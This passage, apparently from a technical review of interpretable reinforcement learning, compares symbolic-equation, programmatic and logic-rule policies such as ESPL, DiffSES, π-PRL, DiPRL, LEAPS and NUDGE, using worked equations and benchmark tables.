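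The saving came with longer equations. ESPL's averaged 12.9 terms and operators against DSP's 8.3, which Guo and colleagues call "only slightly longer" but is more than 50 per cent longer. DSP balanced the double pendulum with a single quantity multiplied by a number, and earned 98 per cent of the return that ESPL earned with an equation of length 15. Someone who wants to understand the controller might well prefer DSP's shorter equation.

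### Reading ESPL's equations

The two methods produced closely related equations for the pendulum task, in which a weak motor has to swing a rod upright and hold it there. Let c and s be the cosine and sine of the rod's angle from upright, and v its speed of rotation.

DSP: torque = −7.08s − (13.39s + 3.12v)/c + 0.27

ESPL: torque = −(4.27c + 0.62)(1.9s + 0.42v)

Near the top, c is close to 1, so under both equations the motor pushes against the lean and the rotation, which steadies the rod. When the rod hangs down, c is close to −1 and the sign of the speed term flips. The motor then pushes in the direction the rod is already moving, which builds up the swing. In both equations, the bracket that contains the speed weights s between 4 and 5 times as heavily as v. Vos and Verwer's near-optimal trees needed 64 leaves or more for a comparable task, swinging up the pole in cart pole.

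Lunar lander, on which small trees trained on reward had done badly, also has a readable controller for its main engine:

thrust = (0.14 − 2.57u)(0.48 − 0.68 log(0.5h)) − 1.44

Here h is the height and u is the vertical speed, which is negative when the craft is falling. The engine fires if the result is above 0. If the craft falls at a speed of 0.5, the result is −0.08 at a height of 1 and 1.48 at a height of 0.2, so the engine stays off at first and fires hard near the ground. ESPL's average return of 284 is well above the −57 of SYMPOL's trees, but ESPL could vary the strength of the engines while the trees could only switch them on or off, so the gap can't be attributed to the equations alone.

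The equation for the side engines is much harder to follow, because it contains a cosine of a sine inside a fraction. One of the three Hopper equations has exponentials of products of weighted sums in both its numerator and denominator. Guo and colleagues concede that complex tasks lead to complex equations that are harder to interpret.

The printed equations can also mislead. ESPL's division returns 0 whenever the denominator is below 0.01, including when it is negative, and its logarithm treats any input below 0.001 as 0.001. The penalty makes such inputs rare in training, but a reader who evaluates a fraction with a negative denominator by ordinary arithmetic will get the wrong action.

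### What people still choose

DSP and ESPL need much less human preparation than NDPS because nobody has to know that PID control suits the task. People still supply the named state variables and the list of operators, and in ESPL they also decide where the operators go. The ESPL experiments all use a layout with more multiplications and divisions in the early layers, which Guo and colleagues describe as a heuristic choice.

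With a plain layout, in which each layer receives only the previous layer's results, the return on the bipedal walker fell from 309 to −12. Connecting every layer to the state and to all earlier layers raised it to 299, so the arrangement of the operators added only about 10 points. Replacing the keep-or-drop probabilities with a standard penalty on the size of the weights reduced the return to 7.

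The designers also set the target size, the strength of the size penalty and the length of the shrinking phase separately for different tasks. For a running robot that had to match changing target speeds, they added an operator that works like a gradual if-then-else.

That robot was part of an extension in which one trained system writes a new equation for each variant of a task. In variants of cart pole with different pole lengths and motor strengths, the system collects a little experience, and a neural network then fills in the coefficients for the pole's lean and spin. The coefficients rise as the pole gets longer or the motor weaker. Each finished equation takes about 4 arithmetic operations per decision, compared with 184,000 for the comparable network. A person can read each equation, but the rule that produces it remains inside a neural network.

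*S-REINFORCE* (2023) falls between a search like DSP's and a gradient method like ESPL's. It trains a neural policy in the usual way and, during training, evolves equations to approximate it. Its stated aim is to explore many forms of equation with a reasonable amount of computing, and it needs no pretrained network.

### Four minutes of cart-pole data

The savings were greater still in an industrial setting where the learner could not experiment. In *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning*, Hein, Limmer and Runkler (2020) at Siemens learned cart-pole policies from a fixed batch of 10,000 recorded transitions, a little over four minutes of data at 0.025 seconds per step. Existing controllers in factories and power plants often leave such records, while trial and error on the real equipment would be dangerous.

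Hein and colleagues first trained a small neural network on the batch to predict the next state and the reward. This network is a stand-in for the environment, not an oracle. A genetic algorithm then evolved equations, scoring each by how it performed in the learned model over 100 steps. It returned the best equation at each level of complexity, and the user chose among them. One simple result was

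force = 6.98 × lean + 2 × spin + position + 0.94 × speed

Unlike DSP's equation, this one includes the cart's position and speed, because the reward also required the cart to stay near the middle of the track.

They used the same batch to learn fuzzy rules, which can be partly true. Each rule has a typical state and an output, and it gets more weight the closer the current state is to its typical state. The action depends on the weighted average of the outputs. Two rules were enough to balance the pole, but a reader has to average their outputs to find the action, as with the overlapping rules of XCS.

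The table gives average penalties, where lower is better. The first column comes from the learned model and the second from the actual cart-pole simulator.

| Controller | Readable | Learned model | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear controller from control theory | Yes | 2.23 | 3.01 |
| PID controller, tuned by hand | Yes | 2.03 | 3.04 |
| Neural network, weights found by swarm search | No | 1.83 | 2.83 |
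| Neural Q-function, best version selected with the model | No | 2.71 | 5.4 |
| Fresh plan at every step, using the model | No | 1.25 | 4.20 |
| Fuzzy rules, swarm search | Yes | 1.82 | 2.69 |
| Fuzzy rules, genetic search | Yes | 1.81 | 2.80 |
| Equations, genetic search | Yes | 1.88 | 2.71 |

The equations were readable and still did slightly better here than the neural policies. The planner's results show why restricting a policy's form can help. The planner had by far the lowest penalty in the learned model but one of the highest in the simulator, because it could choose any sequence of actions, including ones that exploited the model's errors. A short equation has less freedom to exploit those errors.

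The team then built a real cart and pole from cheap parts. A person drove the cart with a game pad to produce about 17,000 transitions. Because the sensors were noisy, the learner received the last ten readings of five quantities, or 50 inputs in all. The genetic search selected four kinds of reading:

force = 25θ(t) − θ(t−9) / (0.65 + θ̇(t−8)) + ρ(t−7) + ρ̇(t−1)

θ is the angle of the pole, ρ the position of the cart, a dot marks a speed, and the brackets show how old the reading is. The first equation they tried balanced the pole. A careful reader will also notice that the fraction grows without limit as the pole's earlier speed approaches −0.65. In this set-up speed means the change in angle per step, so the fault could never matter if the angles are in radians, where 0.65 is 37 degrees, but it might if they are in degrees.

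A readable policy can therefore need very little data and little human preparation. However, the task has four state variables, and it is much harder to learn a model accurate enough to search in for a walking robot or a video game. The amount of data also does not include the computing used to test equations inside the model.

### Equations for video games

An equation over raw pixels would be far too long. *Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Sharan and colleagues, 2022) presents DiffSES (Differentiable Symbolic Expression Search), which places an object detector between the screen and the equation. The detector, SPACE, learns to pick out moving objects without labels, though it did poorly in the comparison with OCAtari's memory reader. DiffSES takes the 16 objects SPACE detects with the most certainty and records the horizontal and vertical position and speed of each, which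 gives 64 inputs. Training has three stages.

1. Train an ordinary network on the screen images with PPO.
2. Evolve one equation per action to match the network's outputs on 2,000 samples.
3. Put the first equation in control of its action, leave the others to the network, and improve the equation on reward. Then do the same for the next action.

The third stage resembles DSP's anchoring, except that the initial equations come from imitation. The algorithm usually changes an equation's structure at random, but one time in five it adjusts the constants using gradients.

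In Pong, DiffSES scored 20.2 out of 21, slightly more than the 19.7 of an earlier method that evolved programs with specialised image operators. When Zheng and colleagues let all the equations change at once instead of one at a time, the score in their ablation test fell from 20.2 to 6.4. Without the gradient steps, the score was 12.2. The full version took about 97 minutes. In four other games, the equations scored higher than the network in two and lower in two. The largest shortfall was in *Circus Charlie*, where the equations scored 3,549 and the network scored 4,580.

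DiffSES also handled small control tasks. In a long version of the cart-pole task, its equation scored 10,000 and DSP's scored 8,442, perhaps because DSP's equation leaves out the cart's speed. On the pendulum, DiffSES found the same product form as ESPL, again with nearly five times as much weight on s as on v.

Zheng and colleagues claim to need less human knowledge than earlier methods, and their list of operators is short, with only arithmetic, comparisons and a few standard functions. But the results depend heavily on the detector. In *Adventure Island 3*, a fully trained detector led to a score of 3,250, while one stopped at 30 per cent of its training led to 1,091. Sometimes the detector split an object into pieces, such as a ring of fire that became four separate objects, and the equation used one of the pieces. This hardly affected the score, but a reader who looks up that variable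 will find only part of the object.

The published Pong equation has leaves labelled X₀, X₁ and so on. Zheng and colleagues describe what its parts "could" mean, such as the height at which the ball will reach the paddle, but they do not show that the equation contains such a part. This weakens the claim that the equations are readable. Zheng and colleagues also report that equations become harder to interpret as the games get harder or the scores improve.

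Their best evidence for equations is a transfer test. They trained policies on *Adventure Island 3* and ran them unchanged on *Adventure Island 2*, which looks different but plays similarly. The equations' score fell from 3,250 to 1,950, while the network's fell from 3,000 to 50. But the network worked from pixels and the equations from detected objects, so the difference in inputs could explain part of the gap. Rajabpour and colleagues found the same kind of problem in earlier comparisons. A network given the same 64 inputs as the equations would have made the comparison fairer.

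### When a language model explains the equation

INSIGHT, which Luo and colleagues presented in 2024, trains a small network to locate objects by distilling that ability from large, general-purpose vision models. Unlike DiffSES, which fixes its detector before learning the policy, INSIGHT continues to train this network on the game's reward, so that it can become more accurate about the objects that matter. The policy consists of polynomials in the objects' coordinates. Because these are hard to read, Luo and colleagues use the language model GPT-4 to explain the policy as a whole or a single decision. They tested the system on nine Atari games.

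Such an explanation may not come from the polynomial. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about Pong. If it is told that the game is Pong and that one variable is the ball's height, it can write, without doing any algebra, that the paddle moves to meet the ball. It could write the same sentence just as fluently about an agent that instead follows the opponent's paddle, a fault that a readable policy should reveal. A reader could check the explanation against the polynomial, but a reader able to do that would hardly need the explanation.

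Reversing the sign of an important coefficient, or replacing the names of the game and its objects with neutral labels, could test whether an explanation is based on the equation or on general knowledge about the game. If the explanation stays the same after the first change, or becomes vague after the second, it is based on general knowledge. Until an explanation passes such tests, it has the same weakness as any after-the-fact account of an opaque network, even though the policy is an equation that anyone could in principle work through.

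## Programs learned without a neural network to copy

When Verma and colleagues removed the neural network that NDPS copied, the search found no program that could drive the harder track. Later methods learn programs from reward alone. Some give every choice between programs an adjustable weight, so that gradients can guide the search. Others test complete programs one after another. In both cases, people still supply the language the programs are written in, and often the skills that a program calls.

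### π-PRL: weighting the rules of a grammar

Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Without Oracles*, presented π-PRL, which learns programs that fit a two-line grammar:

E ::= C | if B then C else E

B ::= θ₀ + θ·x ≥ 0

A program E is either a controller C, which outputs an action, or an if-statement. The if-statement's condition B compares a weighted sum of the state's quantities x with 0. Because only the "else" part can contain another if-statement, every program in this grammar is a rule list, like those of Silva and colleagues. Silva and colleagues fixed the length of each list before training, whereas π-PRL learns the length, up to a limit.

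Training a separate program for every possible length could take millions of steps per program, so π-PRL trains programs of all lengths together. Wherever the grammar allows more than one option, it takes a weighted average of the options' outputs.

Suppose a robot has to decide how sharply to turn. One option is a single controller, which outputs 0.2. The other is an if-statement whose "then" controller outputs 1.0 and whose "else" controller outputs −0.5. In the current state, the weighted sum in the condition is 1.4. The test is gradual, so the "then" part gets a share of 1/(1 + e^−1.4) = 0.80, and the if-statement outputs

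0.80 × 1.0 + 0.20 × (−0.5) = 0.70

The two options have trainable scores, say 0 for the controller and 1 for the if-statement. A softmax, which divides the exponential of each score by their sum, turns these into shares of 0.27 and 0.73. The robot therefore turns by

0.27 × 0.2 + 0.73 × 0.70 = 0.57

As with a gradual tree, the learner can therefore use gradients throughout.

1. Keep the scores fixed and adjust the constants in the controllers and conditions to increase the reward.
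2. Keep the constants fixed and adjust the scores. Alternate these two steps until the reward stops rising.
3. At each choice, keep the option with the larger share and delete the other.
4. Train the constants of the remaining program further.

In the example, step 3 keeps the if-statement, and the robot's turn changes from 0.57 to 0.70. Making the condition a strict yes-or-no test as well would change the turn to 1.0. Qiu and Zhu left the conditions gradual in their finished programs, so a reader must blend the outputs of several branches to work out an action.

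### The skills underneath the program

Most of the experiments used simulated robots, including a four-legged "ant". The ant's controllers mixed four primitives, for moving up, down, left and right, rather than moving its legs directly. Each primitive was a neural network that Qiu and Zhu had already trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

For an ant in a cross-shaped maze with three possible goals, π-PRL learned a program with three branches. The first mixes 95 per cent "up" with 5 per cent "left", the second 95 per cent "left" with 5 per cent "right", and the third 87 per cent "right" with 13 per cent "down". These mixtures are easy to understand, but the conditions that select them are not, because each is a weighted sum of six quantities, including an angle and a distance calculated from the ant's position. Qiu and Zhu explain the program with coloured maps that show where each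 branch is active.

The table shows how far the robot, or the object it had to push, was from the goal at the end. A value of 0 means it reached the goal, and 1 means it ended no closer than it started. The network in the third column, Composition-SAC, mixes the same primitives as π-PRL. The last column gives the results for programs that imitate this network.

| Task | π-PRL | Network with primitives | π-PRL without primitives | Program copied from the network |
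|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, cross-shaped maze | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| Ant, random goal | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Half-cheetah, hurdles | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Robot arm, pushing an object | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Learning from reward worked better than copying on all four tasks, which is further evidence that the closest copy of a network is not always the best policy. On three of the tasks, the primitives mattered even more than learning from reward did. Without them, the ant hardly approached its goal. π-PRL uses no oracle for the task itself, but it depends on uninterpretable networks already trained to walk, jump or push.

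Finding and training the programs took between 0.3 and 8 million steps per task, not counting the training of the primitives. In three of the four tasks, training one program of the final length from scratch took more steps. Results were similar with program depth limits of 5, 6 and 7.

Qiu and Zhu added more human knowledge for harder mazes. A person divides the maze into a coarse grid, marks the walls, the start and the goal, and specifies how each skill moves the ant on the grid. The solver Z3 searches for a plan of one step, then two, and so on until one reaches the goal. π-PRL then learns a separate program for each step of the plan. This was the only one of three methods to solve two tasks in which the ant has to move a block out of its way or push it into a gap. Of the other two methods, one had no map and the other had to learn what the skills did.

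### DiPRL: settling on one program during training

Deleting the less likely options can damage a π-PRL program because they still contribute to its actions. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, address this with a penalty that pushes training towards a single program. Let p_d be the share of the program that ends at depth d. Their measure of uncertainty is the entropy

H = −Σ p_d log p_d

H is 0.58 when two options have shares of 0.27 and 0.73, 0.06 when the shares are 0.01 and 0.99, and 0 when one option has a share of 1. The learner subtracts α(H − H_target) from its objective. The weight α rises while H is above the target and falls while H is below it, so the penalty is weak at first and the learner can try different lengths.

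Hu and colleagues prove that choosing the most likely program deletes at most 1 − e^(−H) of the probability, where H is the entropy. They set the target entropy to a tenth of its maximum. With six possible depths, the target is 0.18, which allows up to 16 per cent of the probability to be deleted, though most runs finished far below the target. A target of zero forced the choice too early and reduced the average reward from 0.95 to 0.61 on a puzzle where the agent must find a key and open a door.

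The next table gives average rewards over three runs. DTSemNets is a decision tree of fixed shape trained with gradients. Like the two program methods, it tests weighted sums of quantities.

| Policy | Cart pole | Acrobot | Mountain car | Key and door | Lunar lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (PPO) | 500 | −63 | −99 | 0.97 | 283 |
| VIPER, copying PPO | 500 | −68 | −97 | 0.55 | 164 |
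| DTSemNets | 327 | −79 | −200 | 0.00 | 258 |
| π-PRL, options just deleted | 500 | −87 | −179 | 0.32 | 240 |
| π-PRL, after further training | 500 | −89 | −172 | 0.66 | 257 |
| DiPRL | 500 | −80 | −111 | 0.95 | 260 |

On the lunar lander, all three methods in the table that learn from reward scored about 260, while SYMPOL's trees, which also learned from reward, scored only −57. SYMPOL's low score was probably due in large part to the form of its tests, which each use one quantity, whereas the conditions in these three methods can combine several. DiPRL also trained for four times as many steps as SYMPOL. But each lunar-lander condition weights all eight quantities, so even a short program is laborious to work through.

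For cart pole, Hu and colleagues print a program with a single condition:

```
if −0.16 − 0.31 × position − 2.1 × speed
   − 6.6 × lean − 2.3 × spin > 0
then left
else right
```

The program's weights on lean and spin are close to those in the equation that Hein and colleagues evolved from four minutes of data. The program scores the maximum of 500. However, the cart-pole programs in the main experiment had an average depth of 4.67, so the printed program is either unusually short or simplified.

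On the robot tasks from the π-PRL paper, Hu and colleagues measured the final distance to the goal, this time without dividing it by the starting distance.

| Task | π-PRL, all options | π-PRL, made strict | π-PRL, after further training | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, hurdles | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Robot arm, pushing an object | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Ant, random goal | 1.84 | 3.05 | 2.35 | 0.99 |
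| Ant, cross-shaped maze | 2.79 | 6.29 | 4.43 | 1.76 |

DiPRL came closest to the goal on every task, although its results varied a lot between the three runs. The entropy penalty can't fully explain DiPRL's better results, because π-PRL had already settled almost completely on one length on the hurdles, yet making it strict still cut its reward from 250 to −849. Hu and colleagues attribute this drop to the switch from gradual to yes-or-no conditions, which their bound on the deleted share does not cover. The same switch ruined the performance of Silva and colleagues' lunar-lander trees.

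π-PRL also did worse here than in Qiu and Zhu's own experiments. Their finished programs kept gradual conditions, and on the maze they trained for about 8 million steps, compared with 5 million here. The new results therefore show that DiPRL is better at producing strict programs, but they don't refute the original results.

Hu and colleagues have not tested whether people understand the programs. They also concede that when a task needs loops, a language with only if-statements may lead to a readable but inferior program.

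### ProRL: choosing between known scheduling rules

*Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), by the same three researchers, uses a different method, ProRL, for factory scheduling. In a job-shop problem, each job is a sequence of operations, and each operation needs a particular machine for a given time. The aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. ProRL uses no gradients.

1. Start with a random program.
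2. Make several variants by replacing part of the program with a random alternative.
3. For each variant, use Bayesian optimisation to find good numbers for the conditions, judging each attempt by when the last job finishes.
4. Keep the best program and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

This resembles the search that failed in TORCS without a sketch, but here the language contains much more knowledge. A program assigns jobs by choosing among five rules that factories already use, such as "take the job with the shortest next operation". Its conditions use five concepts from earlier research, including the share of machines that are free, and it can have at most four levels. One learned program reads as follows.

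```
if 1.00 + 0.79 × LD − 0.84 × AM + 1.20 × AO
   − 0.84 × JD − 1.84 × ST > 0
then take the job with the most work remaining
else if −1.11 − 0.24 × LD + 1.66 × AM + 1.35 × AO
   − 1.98 × JD + 1.46 × ST > 0
then take the job with the fewest operations remaining
else take the job with the shortest next operation
```

AM is the share of machines that are available, and AO is the share of operations that are available. LD measures how unequal the machines' loads are, JD how unequal the jobs' remaining times are, and ST how unequal the operations' lengths are. Suppose AO is 0.4, ST is 0.9 and the other three are 0.5. The first sum is −0.62 and the second is 0.46, so the program takes the job with the fewest operations remaining. If the operations were more similar in length, with ST at 0.4, the first sum would be 0.30 and the program would take the job with the most work remaining.

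The table shows how much longer the schedules took than the best known ones, in per cent. TA and DMU are standard collections of problems, and CP-SAT is a conventional solver.

| Problems (jobs × machines) | Best single rule | PPO network choosing rules | ProRL, 100 episodes | ProRL, 10,000 episodes | CP-SAT, one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA, 15 × 15 | 17.7 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 9.1 | 0.02 |
| DMU, 20 × 15 | 22.8 | 23.3 | 18.3 | 13.4 | 1.8 |
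| TA, 50 × 15 | 15.5 | 14.0 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| DMU, 50 × 20 | 24.1 | 21.2 | 19.6 | 14.4 | 4.8 |
| TA, 100 × 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 3.9 |

ProRL beat the network and every single rule, even with only 100 episodes. Across the benchmarks, 100 episodes took an average of 51 seconds and 10,000 took 22 minutes, compared with 70 minutes for the network. Part of ProRL's advantage is that it needs only the final result of a schedule. PPO has to estimate which decisions helped, which is hard when the only reward comes at the end.

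CP-SAT did better than ProRL on all but the largest of the 16 groups of TA and DMU problems. Hu and colleagues trained on each problem separately, so these figures do not show how well a program would schedule a new set of jobs.

They also prove that the best program's shortfall is at most proportional to cᵈ, where d is the program's depth and c is the factor by which each condition is assumed to shrink the diameter of a region of states. With c = 0.5, four levels would reduce the bound to a sixteenth. But halving a five-dimensional cube four times, across a different side each time, still leaves 63 per cent of its diameter. The theorem therefore gives little support for a depth limit of 4, and the case for that limit rests on the experiments.

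### LEAPS: a map of possible programs

Loops matter most when a task involves repetition. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used the programming language of Karel, a simulated grid robot. Rajabpour and colleagues later used Karel to test how well policies transfer.

| Part of the language | What people supplied |
|---|---|
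| Actions | Move, turn left, turn right, pick up a marker, put down a marker |
| Perceptions | Front clear, left clear, right clear, markers present, no markers present |
| Control flow | While, repeat, if, if-else |

In a task called TopOff, the robot must add a marker to every cell in the bottom row that already has one. A short program can do this:

```
while the front is clear:
    if markers are present: put down a marker
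    move
```

A decision tree with the same perceptions cannot do this. After the robot puts down a marker, markers are still present and nothing else it perceives has changed, so the tree would keep choosing the same action forever. The program moves on because it keeps track of which instruction comes next, a simple form of memory.

Trivedi and colleagues' system, LEAPS (Learning Embeddings for Latent Program Synthesis), needs neither an oracle nor a sketch. It learns to represent programs as points in a numerical space, then searches that space.

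1. Generate 50,000 random programs by combining pieces of the language, without reference to any task. Use 35,000 for training and the rest for validation and testing.
2. Run each program from random starting grids to obtain ten recordings of its behaviour.
3. Train one neural network, the encoder, to turn a program into a list of numbers, and another, the decoder, to turn the numbers back into a program.
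4. For a given task, draw a batch of such lists at random, decode them into programs and measure the reward each one earns.
5. Shift the random draw towards the most successful lists and return to step 4. This is the cross-entropy method, which needs no gradient.

The search works best if programs that behave alike are close together on the map. A program's text is a poor guide to its behaviour, since "repeat twice: move" and "move, move" look different but do the same thing. Training therefore also rewards the decoder for each step at which its program's actions match the original's, up to the first mismatch. A third network learns to predict a program's actions from its list of numbers. Trivedi and colleagues tested how well LEAPS could reproduce the behaviour of four unseen programs. Training on text alone gave an average score of 0.67 out of 1.1, and adding both behavioural objectives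 raised it to 0.84.

The networks can be reused, so a new Karel task requires only steps 4 and 5. The finished policy is an ordinary program that runs without the networks.

### What LEAPS could and could not find

The table gives average rewards over five runs, where 1 is the maximum. The first network received the whole grid as input. The second had a memory and received the same perceptions as the programs.

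| Task | Network, whole grid | Network, same perceptions | VIPER | LEAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Collect markers in four corners | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| TopOff | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Clean a house | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Harvest every cell | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

LEAPS scored best or tied for best on five of the six tasks. Drawing 64 random programs from the map and keeping the best one did much worse, scoring 0.18 on the stairs and 0.33 on TopOff, so the search in steps 4 and 5 improved the results a lot.

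Reading the programs also helps explain some of the scores. For TopOff, LEAPS repeated the topping-up behaviour three times instead of using the general loop shown above. It did so because the row contained three markers on average. This program scored 0.81 on the training grids but only 0.21 on a 100×100 grid. For the harvesting task, LEAPS produced a long list of actions with no loops.

Trivedi and colleagues asked three people who could program but didn't know Karel to improve the programs for three tasks, with half an hour for each program. Changing up to three statements raised the reward by 97 per cent on average, and changing up to five raised it by 125 per cent. Three participants are too few for a precise estimate, but the test is more direct evidence of readability than a program's length, because the participants had to find the faults before they could fix them.

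The human priors in LEAPS are less obvious than a sketch. One is the language, which includes tests for exactly the facts that matter in these tasks, such as whether there is a wall ahead. Rajabpour and colleagues point out that these tests determine everything the agent can observe. Another is the set of random programs used for training. Trivedi and colleagues attribute the poor harvesting result to a good solution being longer and more complex than most of the 35,000 training programs, and they acknowledge that some of these programs must behave at least remotely like a solution. Qiu and Zhu make the same point when they recommend π-PRL for domains where such a collection is hard to generate. Lin, Lee and colleagues write in *Hierarchical Programmatic Option Framework* that earlier programmatic policies still struggle with long and repetitive tasks, despite their loops.

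### Plain search and language models

Later work cast doubt on the need for a learned map. In *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (2024), Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis searched Karel programs directly. Their method changes part of a program and keeps the change if the reward rises, much as ProRL does with its scheduling rules. It did better than LEAPS and required no training on random programs. They found that a search on the learned map was more likely than a direct search to get stuck at a program that no small change could improve. For Karel, then, the neural networks in LEAPS were unnecessary, but the direct search still needed the same perceptions and actions because it used the same language.

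Such a search still begins with random programs, most of which are useless. *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that begins with programs from a large language model instead. Language models make many mistakes in little-used languages, so the model first writes a solution in Python, which the system converts into Karel's language. A local search then improves the programs. From this starting point, the search needed fewer program evaluations than earlier methods.

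The language model supplies a prior, so nobody has to write one for the task, but somebody still has to describe the task to it in words. Gumin and colleagues' 2026 coding agent plays a similar role by writing sketches for game characters. The saving in evaluations doesn't count the computing used to train the language model, which is far more than LEAPS needed.

Karel may also be an unusually favourable test because it is a teaching language, and the model's training data probably includes many similar exercises with their solutions. Using neutral names, as with language models that explain equations, would help to reveal any such advantage, as would using tasks that are not in any textbook.

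## Logic rules and concepts over named objects: NUDGE and SCoBots

A Karel program can test only the conditions that the language's designers provided, such as whether there is a wall ahead. NUDGE and SCoBots, two methods from the Technical University of Darmstadt, also use predefined vocabularies to play video games. NUDGE learns logic rules about objects. SCoBots learn decision trees that test quantities such as the distance between two objects. Kohler and colleagues' 2024 criticism applies to both methods.

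NUDGE's rules look much like the decision lists that Fern and colleagues learned for planning problems, where a block is either on another block or it isn't. In a video game, though, somebody has to decide how near an enemy must be to count as "close by".

### Facts that are partly true

Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, introduced NUDGE, short for "Neurally Guided Differentiable Logic Policies". In GetOut, one of their test games, the agent has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding an enemy. NUDGE learned this rule for it:

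```
jump(X) :- closeby(O1, O2), type(O1, agent), type(O2, enemy)
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and O1 and O2 stand for any two objects. Under this rule, the agent jumps if an enemy is close by.

NUDGE first turns the list of objects on the screen into facts and gives each fact a confidence between 0 and 1. For "closeby", a function calculates the confidence from the distance between the objects. The truth value of a rule's conditions is the product of their confidences. Suppose the confidence is 0.8 that the first object is the agent, 0.6 that the second is an enemy and 0.3 that they are close together. The truth value is then

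0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.144

If the enemy approaches and the last confidence rises to 0.9, the truth value rises to 0.432. NUDGE multiplies this by the rule's learned weight, which is 0.574 in the published policy, to get 0.25. If there are several enemies, it repeats the calculation for each and combines the results with a smooth version of the maximum. A softmax then turns the scores of all the actions into probabilities.

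A rule with more conditions tends to get a lower value because the confidences multiply. Two conditions with a confidence of 0.8 each give 0.64, and four give 0.41. Anyone simulating the policy by hand therefore has to compare numbers as well as read the rules.

### How NUDGE finds its rules

NUDGE uses a neural network to choose candidate rules and reward to set their weights, so it combines distillation with direct optimisation.

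1. Train an ordinary neural network to play the game, and record the states it visits.
2. Start with a very general rule for each action, such as "jump if there is an agent and an enemy".
3. Add one condition to each rule in every possible way. Score each new rule by how closely its action probabilities match the network's, and keep the best k. Repeat until the rules are detailed enough.
4. Create a fixed number of slots for rules. Each slot starts as a random mixture of all the candidates.
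5. Play the game and adjust the mixtures by gradient to increase the reward. A second neural network serves as the critic.

In step 3, NUDGE divides each score by a measure of how often the rule's conditions hold. Otherwise, a rule that applies almost everywhere could outscore a more precise one. The search also depends on which actions the network takes. If the network never jumps, every rule for jumping gets the same score, and the search for that action becomes random.

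When Delfosse and colleagues generated rules without the network's guidance, they used 30 rules for one game and 40 for another. These policies did worse than NUDGE's, which used as few as 6 and 8.

NUDGE's published policies are simpler than the ones it uses to play. For GetOut, the published list shows only one rule from each of five slots. The weights in each slot add up to 1, and in three of the slots the rule shown has less than a third of the weight, with the rest shared among other candidate rules. The weights also have a large effect on performance. In a game called Loot, NUDGE scored 5.66 with its learned weights, but the same rules scored only 0.51, about the same as random play, when every weight was set to 1.

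### What people define

The next table lists the predicates that people supplied for the three games built to test NUDGE.

| Game | Task | Predicates |
|---|---|---|
| GetOut | Fetch a key and reach a door | type, close by, on left, on right, has key, has no key |
| 3Fishes | Eat a smaller fish and avoid a bigger one | type, close by, on top, at bottom, on left, on right, bigger than, high level, low level |
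| Loot | Collect keys and open the matching chests | type, colour, close by, on top, at bottom, on left, on right, has key |

For each predicate, people also have to write the function that calculates its confidence, specify which kinds of objects the predicate applies to, and limit how often a rule may use it. They choose the general starting rules and the number of slots too. The vocabularies fit the tasks closely. In 3Fishes, for example, "bigger than" is exactly what separates food from danger.

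The learned rules have helpful labels such as "right to key", but Delfosse and colleagues added these themselves for clarity. One label in the published 3Fishes policy could mislead readers, because either the label or its rule is wrong. The rule labeled "up to eat" applies when the other fish is bigger than the agent, which is when the agent should flee.

### Scores and computing

All the learners in these experiments received lists of objects, which made the comparison fairer than in some earlier studies, where some learners received pixels and others received objects. NUDGE scored higher than a PPO network in 3Fishes, varied less between runs in GetOut and learned faster in Loot. Delfosse and colleagues then changed the games without retraining the agents.

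| Changed game | Random play | PPO network | NUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3Fishes, where colour decides which fish is safe to eat | −0.64 | −0.37 | 3.26 |
| GetOut, with a larger world and five enemies | −22.5 | −20.9 | 3.60 |
| Loot, with chests of different colours | 0.56 | 0.83 | 5.63 |

For 3Fishes, a person replaced "bigger than" with "same colour" in NUDGE's rules. This shows that the rules are easy to edit, but the network got no comparable help, so the 3Fishes comparison favours NUDGE. The rules worked unchanged in the other two games. On a harder version of Loot with more steps to complete, NUDGE scored 9.2 and the network 8.4, a small gap given how much both scores varied.

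NUDGE also played two Atari games, scoring 6,259 in Asterix and 21.4 in Freeway. Delfosse and colleagues report that it did better than a DQN in Asterix and about as well as one in Freeway. However, an expert had supervised the set of rules for both games, so the scores are weak evidence of how well NUDGE finds rules.

NUDGE trained for 800,000 steps per game, while the PPO network needed 5 million for Loot. But NUDGE also needs a trained network to guide its search, and Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that this requires more computation.

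Memory is a more serious limit. NUDGE writes out every rule for every combination of objects it could apply to. According to *BlendRL* (Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024), NUDGE's memory use grows with the number of these written-out rules multiplied by the number of possible facts. With a thousand of each, that is a million entries. BlendRL represents the rules as a graph, so its memory use grows with the sum of the two numbers, which is 2,000 in this example. On Seaquest, a graphics card with 40 gigabytes of memory could run at most 100 copies of the game at once with NUDGE's method and more than 500 with BlendRL's.

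### SCoBots: relations as inputs to a tree

SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents) also start from named objects, but they use ordinary numbers instead of partly true facts. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built them from three parts that work in sequence.

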